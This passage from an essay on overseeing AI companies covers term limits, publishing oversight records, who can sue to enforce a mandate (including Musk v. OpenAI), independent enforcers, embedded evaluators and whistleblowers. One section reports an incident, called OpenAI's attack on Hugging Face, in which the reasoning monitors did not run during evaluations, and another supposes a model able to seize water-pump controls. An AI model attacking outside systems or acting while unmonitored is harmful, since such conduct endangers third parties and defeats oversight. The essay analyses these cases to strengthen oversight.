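Term limits bring new people into a closed group of overseers, but each departure also risks a worse replacement. With p at 0.3 in the model above, management wins a majority in 16 percent of full renewals. Over three independent renewals, it has a 41 percent chance of winning at least one majority. If outsiders who never favour management fill two seats, that chance falls to 8 percent. Frequent turnover is therefore safer when several parties appoint overseers than when the sitting overseers make every choice.

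Staggered terms slow down both the takeover of a good oversight body and the repair of a bad one. A founder who trusts the first overseers but fears later investors will want more staggering than a founder who is unsure of those overseers.

Strict conflict-of-interest rules shrink the pool of experts, and a short deadline for filling vacancies leaves less time to search. A committee that can halt a model's release needs enough members to meet at a day's notice, so it may have to fill a seat quickly with a decent candidate. A trust that mainly elects directors can search longer for its own members, as long as it keeps the company's board full in the meantime.

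Outside appointment works only if there is a suitable outsider to make the appointments. Jacobsen had an academy he trusted, which had no stake in selling beer. An AI company would need an institution that understands the technology, does not depend on the industry's money and will still care about the job in thirty years. A company that cannot find one may do better to keep self-selection and put more effort into limits, deadlines and conflict rules.

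## Publishing decisions and letting outsiders enforce the mandate

Term limits, deadlines and conflict-of-interest rules help only if someone notices when overseers break them and can act. But whoever checks the overseers may also be careless, biased or open to pressure, so some people conclude that oversight bodies cannot work.

### Who oversees the overseers?

Their objection is a regress, an argument in which every answer raises the same problem again. It has three premises.

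1. Any group with power over a company can drift from its mandate.
2. A group that can drift needs a separate overseer to correct it.
3. That overseer is also a group with power, so it can drift too.

If all three are true, the chain of overseers never ends. In practice it has to stop somewhere, and the last overseer answers to nobody. A founder who puts a trust above the board has only moved this problem from the board to the trust.

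The second premise is the doubtful one, because an overseer doesn't need another overseer above it if checks can run in a circle. The OpenAI Foundation can replace the company's directors, an attorney general can take the Foundation to court, and voters can replace the attorney general. Employees can embarrass any of them by talking to a journalist. None of these groups has final authority, and their interests differ.

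A circle makes drift less likely to go unnoticed, but it can still happen. Suppose three parties each miss half of all serious failures. If they work independently, all three will miss a given failure only one time in eight. But if they all rely on the same company report and it omits the failure, the second and third parties add no protection.

The reply fails when the parties share an interest or a source of information. Managers, staff and stockholders may all gain from an early release, and a state government may want the tax revenue. It also fails when the same people hold several places in the circle, as on OpenAI's two boards, or when the people who want to object have no right to sue. The circle can also be too slow, since a two-year court case will not stop a release next week.

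### What an oversight body could publish

Outsiders need information from sources besides the company. An oversight body could supply much of it by publishing six kinds of record.

| Record | When to publish | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Founding documents and amendments | At once | Prices and individual investors' private terms |
| Appointments, with reasons | On the day | Rejected candidates and references |
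| Votes and dissents | The count at once, the names after two years | Details that would help an attacker |
| Powers used or declined | A count every quarter, reasons within 180 days | Security flaws that nobody has fixed yet |
| Information the company refused | Every quarter | Anything that would identify a customer |
| An account of the year against the mandate | Every year | Only what the other rows leave out |

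Founding documents are the easiest to publish. Not For Private Gain points out that releasing the contract behind the approval right of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) would show how the company interprets "safety and security", the words that determine what the committee can block. Companies can reasonably keep prices confidential, but publishing a definition or a voting threshold would not help a hacker. The large investors who might vote to override a trust probably already know the threshold.

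If Anthropic's trust had published reasons for its appointments, outsiders would not have had to guess which directors it had elected. Published reasons should include any ties between the new member and the company. Naming rejected candidates would discourage good people from applying and would tell the public little about the body making the appointment.

Publishing votes has greater drawbacks. Overseers who expect an audience may perform for it, or keep quiet about a doubt they have not yet thought through. Those with one-year terms may lose their seats for dissenting. But if votes stay secret, a majority can hide a colleague's warning. Publishing the names later protects discussion in the meantime, and an overseer who thinks the public needs to know sooner should be free to publish a dissent that leaves out the dangerous details. Meta's Oversight Board already publishes reasoned decisions,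 although its cases concern posts rather than unreleased products.

The public learned that the SSC had formally delayed two models only because its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in a lawsuit. A published quarterly count of such delays would have revealed this without a trial. The record should also include decisions not to act, with the committee's reasons. If every conversation led to a public entry, managers might stop mentioning half-formed worries. Recording only formal proposals and written warnings would reduce that risk.

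Security also matters more for this record than for any other. Suppose a committee delays a model because testers found that it can take over the controls of a common type of water pump. Publishing that immediately would tell attackers where to look. The committee could instead announce that it had delayed a release on security grounds, send its full reasons to the attorney general in confidence, and publish them once the manufacturer had fixed the pump. A fixed deadline, such as 180 days, would prevent the company from postponing publication forever, and the committee could ask the attorney general for more time if the pump was still unsafe. The committee should choose what to black out and give the reason for each cut, because the company could hide embarrassing facts as well as vulnerabilities.

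Counting refused requests for information has almost no downside. An entry such as "One refusal, to protect a customer's confidentiality" does not identify the customer, but forty such refusals in a year would warrant questions. The company could keep the count low by sending useless documents instead of refusing, so overseers should also list the answers they found inadequate.

The annual account is the one item on the list that OpenAI has already promised in some form. But its agreement with California requires the company to write the report, not the Foundation that oversees it. Not For Private Gain proposes that the report cover eight topics, including whether the SSC reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon and how directors on both boards have handled conflicts between their duties. Another topic is the "stop-and-assist" commitment in the OpenAI Charter, a promise to stop competing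 with and start helping a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Managers can easily write that they remain committed to this. The overseers could use their own account to explain what would trigger the promise, who would decide, and whether they had discussed it that year. Overseers may praise themselves too, but a fixed list of questions makes that harder.

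### Who can take the matter to court

Readers of these records could complain, but most of them could not sue.

| Law | Who can sue | On what terms |
|---|---|---|
| Charity law, for the OpenAI Foundation | The attorney general, the charity's own directors and officers, and some people with a special interest | The attorney general needs no personal stake, but the others must show a recognised one |
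| Delaware's purpose trust law, for Anthropic's trust | An enforcer, the trust's creator, or people named under the statute | The trust's terms can limit who may enforce it |
| Delaware's PBC law, for both companies | Stockholders | They must together hold 2 percent of the shares, or $2 million worth in a listed company if that is less |

An attorney general has the power to act against a captured foundation, but the office usually looks for missing money, and in Pennsylvania it sided with a town against the Hershey trustees.

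Two hundred people with $10,000 of Anthropic shares each could together meet the threshold for stockholders to sue, so a campaign group could qualify by buying shares. But the suit would be about how the company's directors balanced profit with the public benefit, not whether the trustees did their job.

Donors have gained more rights, at least in California. Before 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust there. In *Holt* that year, the state's supreme court let trustees sue as well, partly because one office could not practically do all the enforcement. The court still wanted to protect charities from harassing lawsuits by the general public. In 2005 an appeals court let a donor sue over a professorship in heart and chest surgery at the University of California, Los Angeles. The donor had attached conditions to the gift and complained that the university had not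 hired anyone qualified. FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a 2026 ruling, applied both cases to Elon Musk.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million, most of it in quarterly payments in 2016 and 2017 and in office rent until 2020. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman in federal court. He claimed that his gifts had created a charitable trust that required OpenAI to remain a nonprofit and keep its technology open source, meaning free for others to use and change. He also alleged fraud and unjust enrichment, and accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI break the trust. He asked the court to make OpenAI return more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and undo the restructuring, according to *Musk loses case against OpenAI* (Gold and Delouya, 2026).

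Musk's case depended on whether there was a trust, because without one there was no trust to breach and he had no standing to sue. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers called the question "a toss-up" and refused to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, as Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported. The founders' emails suggested that there was a trust, but there was also evidence that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company himself. In an interview with Fortune (2025), law professor Geeta Kohli Tewari compared a donor without a binding contract to a parent who cannot choose a grown child's career.

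OpenAI then asked the judge to decide the case without a trial. It argued that a donor cannot enforce a charitable trust, and that Musk had in any case given up his interest in the money before OpenAI received it. He had paid much of it through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at another charity. That charity legally owns the money, while the donor takes an immediate tax deduction and advises where the money should go.

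Gonzalez Rogers rejected both arguments after a hearing in January 2026. She relied on the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, an influential summary of American trust law, which lists a trust's creator among those who can sue to enforce it. She also found that Musk had a special interest in how OpenAI used his gifts. The intermediary charities had passed his money on as he advised, and she thought that barring everyone who gives this way from suing would leave many charitable trusts with no one to enforce them.

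The judge left the question of whether Musk had attached his two conditions to be decided at trial. A gift to a charity can create a trust if it is for a specific purpose, even one the charity already pursues, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. She dismissed two of the three claims against Microsoft and kept the claim that it had aided a breach of duty.

The evidence about OpenAI's conduct was mixed. In November 2017, after assuring Musk that he wanted to keep the nonprofit, Brockman wrote in his private notes that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him". After OpenAI created its for-profit arm in 2019, it moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property there. But the law professors Daniel Hemel and John Coates testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm, which had made the nonprofit far richer, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously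 dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

The jurors never got that far. Musk had three years to sue, so his claims failed if he knew, or should have known, of the alleged breach before August 2021. He said he discovered its full extent only in 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion. But Altman had sent him the terms of the for-profit arm in 2018 and a draft announcement in 2019, and Musk had written publicly in September 2020 that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

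On 18 May 2026, the nine advisory jurors took less than two hours to decide that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted their finding. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) quotes OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, calling the decision substantive. He was right that it defeats Musk's claims, but it does not establish that OpenAI kept its promises, because neither the jury nor the judge ruled on that.

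Musk plans to appeal. The day after the verdict he asked for a separate final judgment on these claims, which would let him appeal before the rest of the case ends. By mid-August the judge had not ruled on the request and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language account. The remaining claims mostly concern competition between AI companies. The judge has expressed doubts about them, and in July she appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole case. If it settles, probably no higher court will review her ruling on standing.

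That ruling is fairly narrow. It is one federal trial judge's reading of California law, and other courts need not follow it. It helps donors who can show that they attached conditions to their gifts, but few members of the public have given money or attached conditions.

The time limit is a more general problem, because drift tends to happen in small steps. A donor who sues after the first step can show little harm, but by the time the harm is obvious, the deadline for suing may have passed. With dated public notices of each change, outsiders would know when to object, and the company could show when they had the chance to.

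Musk was also a poor representative of the public. He owned a competitor, xAI, and in February 2025 he and other investors offered $97.5 billion for the nonprofit's assets, as Piedmont Exedra reported. A court that lets rivals sue to enforce a nonprofit's mandate risks the harassing lawsuits that worried the judges in *Holt*. Yet Musk's lawsuit produced sworn testimony and private documents that neither the Foundation nor the attorneys general had made public. Requiring an attorney general's permission to sue would filter out some bad cases but would block a good case against a decision the attorney general had approved.

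### When only the company and its stockholders can sue

Anthropic raised its money from investors, so it has no donors who could sue as Musk did. Under the 2023 terms that Morley and colleagues describe, only the company and its larger, longer-term stockholders can enforce the trust.

Suppose the trustees stop meeting and leave board seats empty while the company releases a model before finishing its safety tests. The managers have no reason to sue, because the trustees' neglect gives them more freedom. Large stockholders may be pleased with the early sales. People the model injures may be able to claim compensation from the company, but they cannot ask a court to make the trustees do their job.

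If the trustees replace two directors to delay the same model, the managers and the stockholders both lose money and can sue. Their lawsuits might well fail, since trustees have wide discretion, but a cautious trustee will still notice that only one side can sue.

The founders widen the gap. If the 2023 rule survived the stock market listing, they may be among the stockholders who qualify, because they have held shares since the company's early days. They also manage the company under the supervision of the trust's directors. The trust and the managers could then check each other, but if they agreed not to, no one outside the company could step in.

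Anthropic could close much of this gap by naming an independent enforcer, such as a retired judge or a university, in the trust's terms. The enforcer would need access to the trustees' records and enough money to pay lawyers without asking the company. The terms should restrict the enforcer to failures that a court can check, such as a seat left empty past a deadline, a missing annual account or a forbidden payment. Someone who could sue over every judgment about safety would become an extra trustee without a trustee's responsibilities. With this restriction, the enforcer could do nothing about trustees who met, published their annual account and filled every seat but were still too lenient.

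### Information that does not pass through management

A lawsuit usually comes after the damage. Overseers can act sooner if they hear about problems from people who do not report to the chief executive.

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face shows what an outside auditor could have found. The company has monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it acknowledged that they "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", according to Not For Private Gain. An auditor could have given the SSC a reason to ask questions just by checking whether the monitors were switched on, without predicting the attack. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published an independent investigation in August 2026, after the attack had ended in July.

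An evaluator who works inside the company can notice such things earlier than one who visits once a year. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, the news agency ANI reported. If these evaluators report only to managers, the trust or foundation overseeing the company will still get the managers' version. The contract should require evaluators to send the same report to the overseers on the same day, and should prevent the company from dismissing them without the overseers' consent. But each additional person with access to an unreleased model could leak its details, and an evaluator who spends years among the staff may come to think as they do.

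Whistleblowers can report what nobody thought to audit. One OpenAI employee admitted after the attack that "related incidents have been happening for a while", so people inside knew more than the public did. Employees need a way to reach the overseers directly, and protection from dismissal if they use it. Whistleblowers can also be mistaken or hold a grudge, so the overseers should have their own auditor check a report before acting on it.

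All of this needs people with time to read the reports, which the SSC's part-time members may not have. Fan and Nguyen would give the work to the company's own board. They propose that state corporate law require every AI startup to have an AI Safety Committee of three independent directors, all experts in AI safety. The committee would consult inside and outside specialists, recommend safety rules to the full board, and require regular audits of whether the company follows them. They base the proposal on the audit committee of a listed company, which supervises the accounts and outside auditors and handles complaints about accounting. They accept that the requirement would cost young companies money they need for building models, but think the danger justifies it.

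The comparison with audit committees is helpful because those directors have a defined job and a professional they can call on. But accountants work from long-established standards, whereas AI safety auditors would have to judge a company largely against rules it wrote for itself. The securities regulation that Fan and Nguyen cite also requires less than they suggest, since the passages they quote mostly make a company disclose whether it has such committees and whether their members are independent. A state could begin with a similar disclosure rule, which would cost startups less.

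Their committee would also have weaknesses as an oversight body. It would make recommendations to the board, but the proposal gives it no veto. Fan and Nguyen want it to make safety a priority "for the benefit of the shareholders", so its members would still answer to the people who gain from a fast release. They suggest that the National Venture Capital Association, the trade body of the startups' investors, could publish a list of candidates, which would let investors help decide who counts as a suitable critic.

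The proposal would add the most at companies that have no trust or foundation. At OpenAI, the SSC already has stronger powers than the proposed committee would, and it sits outside the company's board. At Anthropic, three directors who know AI safety would help fill a gap in the trustees' expertise, and the trustees could ask them what management had left out. Fan and Nguyen treat the departure of safety researchers from OpenAI in 2024 as a sign that its two-part structure had failed. They may be right, but an advisory committee might not have persuaded the researchers to stay either.

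Lawmakers have so far regulated the companies rather than their overseers. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, exposes OpenAI to penalties if it breaks its published safety framework. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and WXXI News reported that developers had to start registering in November 2026. A company can follow its published framework even if its trustees never attend a meeting. These laws may still help overseers by making management write documents it otherwise wouldn't have.

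The White House accord of 29 September 2026, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, comes closer to what Fan and Nguyen want. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Its reported terms concern the company and do not give a trust or foundation the right to see the auditor's report, or outsiders the right to act when the overseers ignore one.
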